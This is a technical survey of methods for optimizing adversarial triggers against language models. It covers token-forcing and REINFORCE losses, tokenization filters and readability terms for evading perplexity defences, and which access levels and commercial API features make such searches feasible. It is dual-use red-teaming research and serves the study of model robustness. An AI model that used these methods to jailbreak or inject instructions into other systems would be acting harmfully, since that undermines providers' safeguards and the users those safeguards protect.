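If the loss is a poor stand-in, a better loss should improve the results. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Gemma 3 12B. They always used the same optimizer, MAC, a version of GCG that adds momentum from earlier gradients. Each variant changed one thing about the basic recipe and produced 45 triggers, from 15 instructions with three random seeds each. They compared the variants by their universality on held-out instructions.

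Changing the loss did not consistently improve on plain token forcing. Median universality was slightly lower with a margin loss or an added attention term, and slightly higher with an added activation term. It was also lower when the loss stopped counting target tokens once they reached a probability of 60%, a change meant to concentrate the search on the remaining tokens.

Changing the target string helped much more. The standard target was a generic phrase of agreement. When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced it with text closer to what the model itself would write in such a reply, median universality rose by a factor of more than 1.5, and the whole distribution of scores moved up. Distillation from a teacher with a similar reply style did about as well. Distillation also changes the loss, but the new target was enough on its own, so the target probably accounts for most of the improvement.

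A likely reason is that a generic target requires two changes at once. If the toy model would naturally begin a German reply with "Klar", a trigger that forces it to begin with "Für" must change both the language and the model's usual phrasing. Part of the search then goes into a difference in style that doesn't matter to the attack. Geisler and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. On a different model, Llama 3 8B, replacing the generic target with one generated to suit the model raised the success rate of token forcing from 35% to 70%.

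The negative result about losses is less certain. Wang and colleagues had found that their attention term raised GCG's average success rate from 64.3% to 70.6%. Success rose on all seven models, although several gains were only 1 to 4 points on 100 requests. In their main test, they measured success on the requests used in the search, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif measured it on held-out instructions. The two studies also differ in model, optimizer, and which positions the attention term covers.

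The number of training instructions also seems to matter. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized each trigger on ten instructions at once, the attention term and the variant that ignores solved tokens both reached about 1.5 times the baseline median. The latter result fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that a search can waste effort on inputs it has already solved, since ignoring solved tokens leaves much less to gain from those inputs. But this comparison had only seven triggers per variant. Targets in the model's own style still did best among these changes, at about 2.9 times the baseline. The study supports trying a better target before a more elaborate loss, at least on this model, but it doesn't show that the other losses are useless.

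### Scoring sampled outputs

Even a well-chosen target is a guess about how the wanted reply will begin. Geisler and colleagues remove the guess from the objective by maximising the expected reward

E[R(y)] = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

where y runs over all possible outputs and R(y) is a judge model's score between 0 and 1. If the score equals the probability that y shows the behaviour, this expectation is the probability of the behaviour under the trigger. In the Oslo example, a judge that recognises German would prefer trigger D to trigger C.

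The judge's score has no gradient with respect to the trigger, but the expected reward does. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇E[R(y)] = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

This identity is the basis of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. The factor log p(y | x) is the negative of the token-forcing loss, with the sampled output as the target. The optimizer can therefore sample outputs, have the judge score them, and use prefill logits to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

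The method weights each output by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of three sampled replies is in German (reward 1) and two are in English (reward 0), the weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the search minimises L(German reply) − 0.5 L(first English reply) − 0.5 L(second English reply). If all three replies failed, every weight would be zero and the loss would not guide the search, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that pushes the model away from all of them. With a single fixed output and a reward of 1, the method reduces to ordinary token forcing.

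Estimating the expectation accurately would require many random samples per step, which takes too much computation. Geisler and colleagues use at most four outputs: the usual fixed opening with a continuation, one random sample, the model's most likely reply, and the best successful reply so far. This makes the estimate biased, and they acknowledge that their practical loss is not strictly consistent either. The choice of outputs strongly affects the success rate. On Llama 3 8B, adding just the random sample left it at about 35%, adding the best earlier reply raised it to 56%, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73%.

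They tested the objective on 200 requests that chat models should refuse, using both GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD), which optimizes continuous mixtures of tokens. The table gives the success rates for one attempt per request.

| Model | GCG, token forcing | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, token forcing | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
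| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

REINFORCE did better in all ten comparisons, though the 5-point gain on Llama 2 with PGD could easily be chance. With GCG, much of the benefit came from using the REINFORCE loss to choose between candidates. On Llama 3, this selection beat ordinary GCG by a large margin even when the candidates were generated by random replacement, without a gradient.

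REINFORCE has a smaller advantage over token forcing when token forcing uses a well-chosen target instead of a generic one. On Llama 3, token forcing with a target suited to the model reached a 70% success rate, nearly as high as REINFORCE with the generic target. Combining REINFORCE with the suited target raised the rate to 81%. A better target string alone could therefore provide most of the 38-point gain in the table, and generating one took about five minutes per request on two graphics cards.

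REINFORCE also needs more computation per step. On Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. A REINFORCE step took 2.6 seconds when the replies were short and unsuccessful, and up to 13.2 seconds when they were long and successful. Of those 13.2 seconds, sampling the replies took 3.4 and scoring the candidates against replies of up to 128 tokens took 8.9. Both versions of GCG ran for 500 steps, so REINFORCE used more computation to reach the success rates in the table. Geisler and colleagues also compared the two by running time on Llama 3, letting ordinary GCG run for up to 5,000 steps. REINFORCE was ahead at most time limits, so extra computation alone does not explain its advantage there.

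The search can also find replies that score well with the judge without showing the behaviour. In the GCG experiments, the same judge model guided the search and decided the final success rate, so some of the gain may come from such replies. The PGD experiments used separate judges for the search and the test, so their results can be compared. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with replies cut off at 128 tokens, REINFORCE's success rate was 96% on the search judge and 70% on the test judge. The gap was much smaller for token forcing, which never used the search judge's scores, at 66% and 58%. REINFORCE's improvement over token forcing was therefore 30 points on the search judge but 12 on the test judge. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic faults in a random selection of replies, but a judge that takes no part in the search is a safer basis for the final score.

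## Which token sequences are allowed as triggers

The feasible set T in the search formula is a modelling choice, and it affects the result as much as the loss does. Someone running a model on their own computer can feed it any tokens, but someone posting a comment on a web page can send only text, perhaps no more than 200 characters, and a moderator may delete anything that looks like gibberish. A search over all 20-token sequences suits the person running the model, but it may return a trigger that the commenter could never use.

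A smaller set of allowed triggers can't contain a better trigger than the full set, and it may exclude the best one. But optimizers rarely find the best trigger, so shrinking the set may still help them by removing useless candidates.

### The tokenization round trip

An optimizer edits token ids, the numbers that identify vocabulary entries, but most systems accept text. The searcher has to decode the ids into text, which the system then encodes into ids again. Different id sequences can decode to the same text, but the encoder produces only one of them.

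A toy vocabulary has the entries 1 "sun", 2 "flower", 3 "sunflower" and 4 " red" (with a leading space). Its encoder always takes the longest entry that matches the start of the remaining text. The search is comparing two candidate triggers.

| Candidate | Decoded text | Ids after encoding | Loss in the search | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | sunflower red | 3, 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1, 4, 2 | sun redflower | 1, 4, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

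The search selects the first candidate because its loss is 0.8, but a model given the trigger as text receives two other tokens instead of those three, and the optimizer never tested one of them. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives a real case in which the tokens for "no" and "body" become the single token for "nobody" when the text is tokenized again.

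Yan and Murawaki also measured how often this happens in text that models write themselves. With Llama 2 7B, 3.9% of 25-token texts and 33.6% of 200-token texts came back as different tokens. The rates for Qwen2.5 7B were 8.7% and 39.4%. Optimized triggers probably fail more often than ordinary text of the same length. Among the 64 most likely next tokens at each step, those that would break the round trip made up 1.5% of the options on Llama but only 0.18% of the probability. The model is therefore less likely to generate these tokens, but an optimizer that chooses tokens for their effect on the loss does not penalize them for breaking the round trip.

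Changing a single token can greatly alter the effect of an optimized prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for token sequences that would lead a model to the same outputs as ordinary prompts. Replacing individual tokens with a marker for an unknown token generally changed the model's outputs more for the optimized prompts than for those written by people. The marker is a harsher change than a different encoding of the same text, but the result suggests that most tokens in an optimized sequence are needed for its effect.

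#### Filtering candidates

The usual remedy is to decode each candidate, re-encode the text, and drop the candidate if the token ids differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif list this filter for five of the 14 optimizers they compare, including GCG and MAC. QCG, another of the 14, re-encodes each candidate and scores the resulting tokens, so the loss is correct for the text, but the trigger may change length during the search.

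A check on the trigger alone can miss changes at its edges, because its first and last tokens can merge with the template. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) examined 8,564 boundaries between a model's text and a tool's output. Encoding the two sides together instead of separately changed the tokens at 19 of them, each time because an equals sign merged with a full stop or minus sign after it. Whether neighbouring tokens merge can also depend on text further away. *ReTokSync* (2026) explains that many tokenizers first split the text into segments at spaces, punctuation and line breaks, and never merge tokens across a split. The safest check is therefore to encode the whole input with each template.

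Even this check assumes that the text arrives unchanged. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* constructed six test conversations, and reapplying the chat template changed the text itself in four of them.

The filter takes some time. *Look It Up* (2026), a method for hiding a code in generated text, runs a similar check after every token, which takes 0.70 milliseconds on Llama 2 7B. At that speed, checking 512 candidates one after another would take about 0.36 seconds. That is probably less than the scoring, which took Geisler and colleagues about 1.2 seconds on a different model.

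The filter also limits which triggers the search can reach. If two neighbouring tokens in a 20-token trigger merge, a single replacement usually has to change one of them to fix the trigger. An optimizer that picks positions at random would change one of the other 18 tokens nine times out of ten, and the filter would reject nearly all of those candidates. The starting trigger should therefore produce the same tokens when it is decoded and re-encoded. A strict filter can also block a good trigger that the search could reach only through one that it rejects.

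When a method builds a trigger from left to right, a partial trigger that changes when converted to text and back to tokens may stop doing so once later tokens are added. Yan and Murawaki found that 88% of the tokens that broke this round trip when Qwen2.5 generated them no longer did so in the finished text, compared with only 9% for Llama. Checking each partial trigger would therefore discard many usable triggers on Qwen2.5 but few on Llama.

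A searcher who can supply token ids directly needs no filter. Researchers studying a model's internals can often do this, but a trigger found this way may have no effect when someone types it.

### Limits on length

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) searched for triggers that make a sentiment classifier mislabel reviews. The classifier was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and they report its accuracy for two trigger lengths.

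| Reviews | No trigger | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Negative | 92.4% | 10% | 1.6% |

These figures do not apply to OPT-350M, a text-generating model that Subhash and colleagues used only to test whether an existing trigger would make it write offensive text.

Five tokens were enough for nearly the full effect on positive reviews. Adding five more lowered accuracy further on negative reviews, by another 8.4 points, though in both rows it cut accuracy to about a sixth of its five-token value. The table gives only one figure per length, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between searches.

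If the limit is a maximum, raising it can't worsen the best available trigger, since all the shorter ones remain allowed. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the search will find a better trigger, and it's even less of a guarantee that the trigger will work better on another model. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) searched for triggers on RoBERTa and used them against classifiers made by fine-tuning it. When they optimized only for the attack, longer triggers succeeded more often on nearly every task. But on film reviews classified by a fine-tuned BERT, which wasn't used in the search, triggers of three, five and seven tokens changed 64%, 36% and 43% of the correct answers.

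The unit of length also matters. A comment box limits characters, and a token can be a single letter or a long word, so two 20-token triggers may take up very different amounts of space.

### Limits on vocabulary

In their comparison of optimizers, Ben-Tov and Sharif fix the trigger at 20 tokens and exclude two groups of tokens. The first is special tokens, such as those that mark the beginning and end of a chat turn. A trigger containing these could change the structure of the conversation, which an ordinary user may be unable to do. The second is tokens with non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters and non-Latin scripts. This also excludes the fragments of characters that some vocabularies contain.

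Both exclusions should also help with the round trip. Yan and Murawaki traced many of Llama's lasting failures to its markers for the start and end of a text. The other two models they studied often produced fragments of characters, which can break the round trip until the rest of each character follows.

Melamed and colleagues made a larger cut, removing about 15,000 of Llama's 32,000 tokens because they did not occur in a body of English text. The resulting prompts had fewer odd characters and reproduced the original outputs about as well as those built from the full vocabulary. They did better on 56 of 100 prompts, which is not a significant difference. Similar performance is plausible because the smaller vocabulary still allows far more sequences than any optimizer can test.

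Banning a few well-chosen tokens can matter more than removing thousands. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searched for 12-token prompts that would make the open model Pythia-12B predict a particular next token, such as "dog". It rejected every prompt that contained the target string, regardless of case. Without this rule, the search often produced prompts that repeated the target word. Such prompts satisfy the loss, but anyone could write them without an optimizer.

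### Readability

Removing odd characters still leaves plenty of meaningless strings of English words. To measure how natural a sequence is, researchers usually ask how well a language model predicts it. The perplexity of a trigger with tokens t_1 to t_n is

PPL(t) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)) )

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and their perplexity is 10. On average, the model predicts them as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last probability falls to 0.00002, the perplexity rises to 100.

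Perplexity depends on the model that does the scoring and on how much text comes before each token. Thompson and colleagues measured ordinary 12-token passages with Pythia-12B. The average negative log-probability per token was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40 at the mean and 121 one standard deviation above it. They treat perplexities up to about 400 as normal for passages this short.

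One reason to study readable triggers is that a defender can reject inputs with unusually high perplexity, so a test that uses only gibberish may overstate how well a defended system resists triggers. Thompson and colleagues instead wanted people to be able to read the prompts and work out what a part of the model responds to.

#### Adding a fluency term to the loss

The search can treat readability as a hard limit, for example by excluding every trigger with a perplexity above 400. More often, researchers add a fluency term to the loss:

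L_total(t) = L_target(t) + λ L_fluency(t)

Here L_target is the original loss, L_fluency is lower for more natural triggers, and λ sets how much fluency counts relative to the original loss. Thompson and colleagues define L_fluency as the average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Suppose trigger A has a target loss of 1.0 and a fluency term of 7, while trigger B has 1.6 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.7 for A and 2.0 for B, so the search selects A. With λ = 0.5, they are 4.5 and 3.6, so it selects B. An earlier paper, *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), gives each term its own weight, with the two weights summing to 1.

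Xu and Wang define the fluency term differently:

L_fluency(t) = −(1/(n−1)) Σ_{i=2…n} p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1))

This term averages the probabilities rather than their logarithms, and skips the first token because nothing in the trigger comes before it. The difference matters when a trigger contains one very unlikely token. In the example above, lowering the last probability from 0.02 to 0.00002 would raise the average negative log-probability by 2.3 but Xu and Wang's term by less than 0.01. Their search therefore gains little by replacing an extremely unlikely token with a somewhat less unlikely one.

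The term made the triggers more natural by some measures. When Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT to choose between texts containing their triggers and texts with triggers from a search without the term, it chose theirs in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the task and trigger length. However, they acknowledge that human evaluation still found their triggers not natural enough. The term also covers only the trigger's own tokens. A universal trigger has to work on many inputs, so even a fluent one will often be unrelated to the text around it.

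#### What readability costs

A suitable λ is hard to know in advance, so Thompson and colleagues ran the search with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and kept the best prompt for each. The resulting prompts cover a range of compromises. Those for the target "dog" include the following, where the last column is the probability of "dog" divided by that of the most likely other token.

| Perplexity of the prompt | Logit of "dog" minus best rival | Probability ratio |
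|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| 208 | 3.24 | 26 |
| 341 | 3.59 | 36 |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 |

At first, a small loss of readability was enough to make "dog" the most likely next token. Beyond a perplexity of 208, further gains required much larger losses of readability, and making "dog" four times as likely relative to its rival took a prompt with about 90 times the perplexity. Searches for two other target words showed the same general pattern, but the exact figures are less dependable because Thompson and colleagues ran only two searches per word. In 60 searches for prompts that activate a single neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start.

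Melamed and colleagues also found that adding a fluency penalty made their prompts more readable, but the search without it matched the original outputs more closely on 70 of 100 prompts. Readability itself can't explain the difference, because the original prompt is readable and matches its own outputs perfectly. The penalised search either failed to find a prompt that good or gave up accuracy for fluency.

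Xu and Wang's results are less regular. On film reviews classified by BERT, raising the weight of the fluency term from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate of three-token triggers from 64% to 35%, but raised that of five-token triggers from 36% to 60%. The search optimized the triggers on a different model, so these opposite changes may largely reflect chance differences in how well the triggers transferred to BERT.

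#### Drawing tokens from a language model

Some optimizers favor readable triggers when they propose candidates. They build the trigger from left to right, draw candidates for each next token from a language model's predictions, and use the loss only to choose among those candidates. Ben-Tov and Sharif include two such methods, both based on beam search, which keeps several partial triggers at a time. BEAST samples from the attacked model's full next-token distribution, so unlikely tokens can enter the trigger but rarely do. AdvDecoding uses a separate, smaller model and considers only its ten most likely tokens at each step.

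AdvDecoding tests only the ten most likely next tokens at each position, so there are 10^20 possible 20-token triggers for a given starting text, instead of the 10^100 that a vocabulary of 100,000 allows. Most of the excluded sequences are gibberish, but some may have a much lower loss.

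## What the optimizer can send to the model and read back

BEAST and AdvDecoding both build triggers from left to right, but they need different access to the target model. To extend the trigger, BEAST needs the target model's score for every vocabulary entry at each step. AdvDecoding gets its candidates from a smaller model on the searcher's own computer and needs the target model only for the loss. If a provider returns only generated text, BEAST can't run, but AdvDecoding can with any loss that depends only on text.

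Papers usually describe access as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model's parameters and architecture. A grey-box attacker has no direct access to the parameters but can observe the model's responses. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and can only send inputs. In practice, grey-box and black-box are hard to tell apart because almost anyone who can send an input can also see the reply. Li and colleagues classify two methods as black-box even though both repeatedly query the attacked model for feedback, which fits their definition of grey-box.

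One method is black-box in another sense, because it sends nothing to the target model during the search. It scores candidates by the activations of a surrogate, a stand-in model to which the searcher has full access. But two of the five models tested also served as surrogates. When the surrogate and the target are the same model, the search uses the target's internal activations, so its success is not evidence about an attacker who lacks that access.

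Other authors use the labels just as loosely. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 37 papers on attacks that slip instructions into a model's input, and counts 9 as white-box and 28 as black-box. Among the 14 papers that used an optimizer, it describes the six gradient methods as white-box and the other eight as black-box. Yet it lists logits as the signal for two of the white-box methods and one of the black-box methods. Other black-box methods on its list read search rankings, a reward or a surrogate's activations, and one makes no queries.

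Ben-Tov and Sharif call both BEAST and RAL black-box. RAL is a gradient method modified to choose replacements with random numbers instead of the gradient. But they list full logits as a requirement for BEAST, and sending token ids rather than text as a requirement for RAL, so an interface that accepts and returns only text supports neither.

"White-box" is ambiguous too. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who has the model's weights and also knows all the text around the trigger and every filter that processes it. An attacker can have the weights without knowing the rest. The label also covers everything the searcher could read, which may be far more than the optimizer uses. GCG with its usual loss ignores the attention weights, and in the same paper, a search that used them did much better than GCG against models trained to ignore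 planted instructions. A model that resists GCG may therefore still be vulnerable to a white-box search with a different loss.

### Levels of access

Knowing what the searcher can send to the model and what comes back is more informative than the labels. The table lists the main levels of access, each with an example of a search that needs it.

| Level of access | What it makes computable | Search that needs it |
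|---|---|---|
| Send embeddings | The loss for soft tokens | PEZ |
| Send token ids | The loss for any token sequence, including those that text can't reproduce | RAL |
| Send text | The loss or reply for whatever tokens the text becomes | QCG |
| Read gradients | Estimated effects of all single-token replacements | GCG |
| Read activations | Losses on the model's internal state | IRIS |
| Read full logits | The model's own predictions for the next trigger token | BEAST |
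| Read prefill logits | Token forcing, margin and distillation losses | QCG with token forcing |
| Read the first-token log-probability | How likely the reply is to begin with a chosen token | Random search with a first-token loss |
| Read generated text | A judge's score, or a check for success | Random search with a judge's score |

PEZ optimizes soft tokens and rounds them to real ones. IRIS adds an activation term to GCG's loss. QCG and random search change tokens at random and keep the changes that lower the loss.

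The levels for sending are nested, since anyone who can send embeddings can look up those of ordinary tokens, and anyone who can send token ids can send the ids that a given text would produce. The levels for reading need not be, because a remote service can offer almost any selection of them, although someone with the parameters can compute them all. For instance, a service may return log-probabilities for the tokens it generates but no scores for a target that the user supplies. An embedding model returns a vector instead of text, and a classifier returns class scores or just a label.

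Full logits give scores at every position of the input, whereas prefill logits give them only at the positions of the target. BEAST uses the scores at positions in the middle of the trigger, so it needs full logits.

### Requirements add up

In general, the model must provide every signal that either the optimizer or the loss requires, a rule Ben-Tov and Sharif state for their software. GCG needs gradients whatever loss it minimises. QCG can work with plain text, but it needs prefill logits when the loss is token forcing.

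| Optimizer | Loss | What the searcher must send | What must come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCG | Token forcing | Text | Prefill logits |
| QCG | Judge's score | Text | Generated text |
| RAL | Judge's score | Token ids | Generated text |
| RAL | Activation term | Token ids | Activations |
| GCG | Token forcing | Token ids | Gradients and prefill logits |
| GCG | Judge's score | No model suffices | No model suffices |

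Calling a search "gradient-free" doesn't fully describe the model access it needs. A gradient-free optimizer with a token-forcing loss still can't run on a service that returns only text, because the searcher can't compute the loss from text alone. Replacing the loss with a judge's score removes this obstacle but gives the search a much coarser signal.

GCG can't optimize a judge's score, even with full access to the model, because it needs a gradient and the score isn't differentiable. The REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues gets around this, but it needs generated text, prefill logits and gradients, which is more access than either ordinary token forcing or a judge's score requires.

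Ben-Tov and Sharif applied the rule to 15 optimizer configurations, 9 losses and 5 kinds of model. That left 113 valid combinations, spread very unevenly across the kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Where it runs | Valid combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Searcher's computer | 79 |
| Embedding model | Searcher's computer | 14 |
| Classifier | Searcher's computer | 14 |
| Language model | Behind an API | 3 |
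| Embedding model | Behind an API | 3 |

An API lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The six combinations that work through an API each use one of three optimizers, random search, QCG or AdvDecoding. The only usable loss for a language model is the judge's score. For an embedding model, it is cosine similarity, which the searcher can compute from the vector that the service returns. None of the six uses token forcing, the loss used in most of the published results.

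Searches through an API can succeed even though few of the combinations allow them. Ben-Tov and Sharif used random search with cosine similarity on a commercial embedding model, and the triggers worked on most of the held-out queries. The counts also depend on what the catalogue contains. Token forcing, margin and distillation all need prefill logits and work with all 15 optimizer configurations, so these three losses account for 45 of the 113 combinations.

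A combination can also be missing from the matrix because the software doesn't support it. The component that connects Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolbox to remote language models returns only text, although some services also provide log-probabilities. Random search could use the first-token loss with those services, but the matrix lists that pairing only for models on the searcher's own computer. The matrix reliably shows what needs gradients or internal signals, but the searcher has to check the provider's documentation to find out what a particular API returns.

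### How much one query reveals

Two feasible searches can need very different numbers of queries because some signals carry far more information than others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a trigger of 20 tokens, a single backward pass estimates the effect of about 2 million single-token replacements. A loss query scores only one replacement, but the score is exact. At the rate Geisler and colleagues measured, about 2 milliseconds per candidate, scoring all 2 million would take more than an hour for each step of the search.

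The 2 million estimates contain less information than their number suggests. The backward pass produces one slope for each number in the trigger's embeddings, so a 20-token trigger with 4,000 numbers per embedding gives 80,000 slopes. The searcher then calculates the estimates by multiplying these slopes by the embedding table, which the searcher already has.

The estimates can also be too rough to help. In a study of models trained to resist planted instructions, Pandya and colleagues ran GCG with and without its usual gradient guidance. On average, the loss fell almost equally fast in both versions. The training may have made these models' gradients less informative than those of ordinary models, so the result doesn't settle how useful gradients are in general. But it does mean that the number of estimates a gradient provides is a poor measure of its usefulness.

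#### Pass-or-fail readings

The least informative result the optimizer can read back is whether a trigger worked. This carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives an upper limit of log₂(l) bits for a query whose answer is one of l distinct values. A reply of one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can therefore carry up to 16.6 bits.

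In a trigger search, the reading usually carries much less than one bit, because the searcher can predict the answer. Suppose that one trigger in a million works and the searcher tests triggers at random. If a test succeeds with probability p, its expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.00002 bits for p = 0.000001. Singling out a working trigger takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. At 0.00002 bits per test, this comes to nearly a million tests, about as many as random guessing needs. A search can do better only if triggers similar to a successful one also tend to succeed, and it has to find a success before it can use this.

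A loss value is more useful than a reply because it changes long before the trigger works. If a replacement raises the probability of the target from 0.0001 to 0.001, the token-forcing loss falls from 9.2 to 6.9, and the optimizer can keep the replacement. Someone who reads only the replies would almost certainly see a failure both before and after the replacement.

Random sampling makes text even less informative. A trigger may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so one reply is a poor estimate of its success rate. A searcher would need several hundred replies per trigger to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one. Prefill logits avoid this noise because the model computes them without sampling.

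#### Measured query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn such comparisons into a general law. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property T, such as whether the attack succeeds, from a signal Z that comes back with each reply. The mutual information I(Z; T) is the number of bits that one reply reveals about T on average. Their main theorem gives the minimum number of queries for an error probability of at most ε as

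N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T)

With ε = 0.01, the numerator is 6.6 bits, so a signal that leaks 0.5 bits per query requires at least 14 queries, and one that leaks 0.05 bits per query requires at least 133.

The theorem can't be right as stated for a yes-or-no property. If every reply reveals T with certainty and both values are equally likely, the leak is one bit and a single query removes all doubt, but the formula demands seven. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for a property with K possible values, which doesn't have this flaw:

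N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z; T)

In a trigger search, K could be the number of possible triggers. Identifying one particular trigger among 10^100 with 99% reliability would take at least 328 pass-or-fail readings, even if every reading gave a full bit of information. The bound is much lower when many triggers work, because the searcher needs to find only one of them.

In one study, researchers ran three kinds of attack on seven language models and counted the queries needed to succeed, up to a limit of 2,000. Attacks given only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries for methods that adapt each query to earlier replies. It gave little or no benefit to a method that only paraphrased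 its starting prompts, because that method didn't use the extra information.

One of the two adaptive methods, GCG, needs gradients, but none of the experiment's disclosure settings includes them. The GCG runs must therefore have had more access than the setting names suggest, either to the model itself or to a surrogate. The other method, PAIR, has a language model revise the prompt and doesn't need gradients. The experiments are decent evidence that richer signals reduce the number of queries needed, but the exact counts may not apply to an optimizer that has only the listed signals.

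### What the searcher must know besides the model

A search can get every signal it needs from the model and still fail because it lacks something else, such as the tokenizer. An optimizer that edits token ids needs the tokenizer to check that decoding the ids to text and re-encoding that text gives the same ids. A searcher who sends text can work without a tokenizer by changing words or characters, but then can't tell how many tokens a candidate contains or whether a small edit changed one token or several.

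A searcher who runs an open model has to wrap the input in the chat template. If they get the template wrong, they compute the loss on an input that the deployed model will never receive. An API normally adds the template automatically, so the searcher doesn't have to know it but can't change it.

Pandya and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything else in the model's input. They acknowledge that this is often unrealistic and use it to represent the strongest possible attacker. An attacker who knows less has to optimize over many plausible contexts, and the trigger may then fail in the real one, as happened on most of the unseen web pages in Johnson and colleagues' experiment.

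Software around the model may also alter the trigger. The two defences that Pandya and colleagues studied remove special tokens from untrusted text before passing it to the model. A search that ignores such a filter may rely on tokens that never reach the model. A searcher who knows about the filter can treat it as a constraint on the feasible set, like a ban on non-ASCII characters.

The number of queries also limits the optimizer, though access labels usually omit it. A search on the searcher's own computer can score hundreds of thousands of candidates. On a remote service, every query may cost money, and Li and colleagues note that frequent queries can violate the provider's usage policies. The next table applies Kaneko and Baldwin's 2,000-query limit to the settings Ben-Tov and Sharif used for three gradient-free optimizers, assuming one query per candidate and template.

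| Optimizer | Candidates per step | Full steps with one template | Full steps with ten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCG | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Random search | 128 | 15 | 1 |
| RAL | 32 | 62 | 6 |

These settings come from a comparison on open models, where large batches of candidates are easy to score. A searcher with few queries would choose smaller batches. Even with smaller batches, 2,000 queries are very few for a method that gets one loss value per query. This limit affects searches for a universal trigger most, as the last column shows.

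### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

A language model API always returns generated text. Two optional features can give a searcher something closer to prefill logits, but providers have restricted both on several of their newest models.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model wrote and of the 1 to 20 most likely alternatives at each step. These values are enough to compute a first-token loss but not for token forcing. In the example of the German reply to "What should I pack for Oslo?", the searcher could read the log-probability of "Für" if it is among the listed alternatives. But if the model begins its reply with "For", all later scores apply to continuations of "For", and the searcher can't learn how likely "Oslo" would have been after "Für".

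The limit of 20 alternatives is a problem at the start of a search, when the target is still unlikely. If the twentieth alternative has a probability of 0.001 and "Für" isn't on the list, the searcher knows only that the negative log-probability of "Für" is at least 6.9. A replacement that makes "Für" ten times as likely may still leave it off the list, in which case the searcher can't see the improvement.

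The other feature is a prefilled response. Anthropic's API reference explains that a request can end with the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Prefilling alone returns no scores for the supplied text. With log-probabilities as well, however, the searcher could in principle recover the token-forcing loss one token at a time, by supplying "Für" and reading the score for "Oslo", then supplying both and reading the score for "brauchst". This takes one query per target token and requires a model that offers both features.

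Models that accept prefilled responses or return log-probabilities have become harder to find. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects prefilled responses with an error, as Claude Fable 5 did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, so they provide no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow it, so a searcher could presumably still read log-probabilities from them with reasoning off. A trigger optimized that way might not work with reasoning on, because the model then writes other text before its answer.

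The evidence for Google's newest models comes from users on the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the models didn't support them. Google may have changed this since. But if the reports are accurate, a search can lose access to log-probabilities from one day to the next, and researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on a model that still has the same name.

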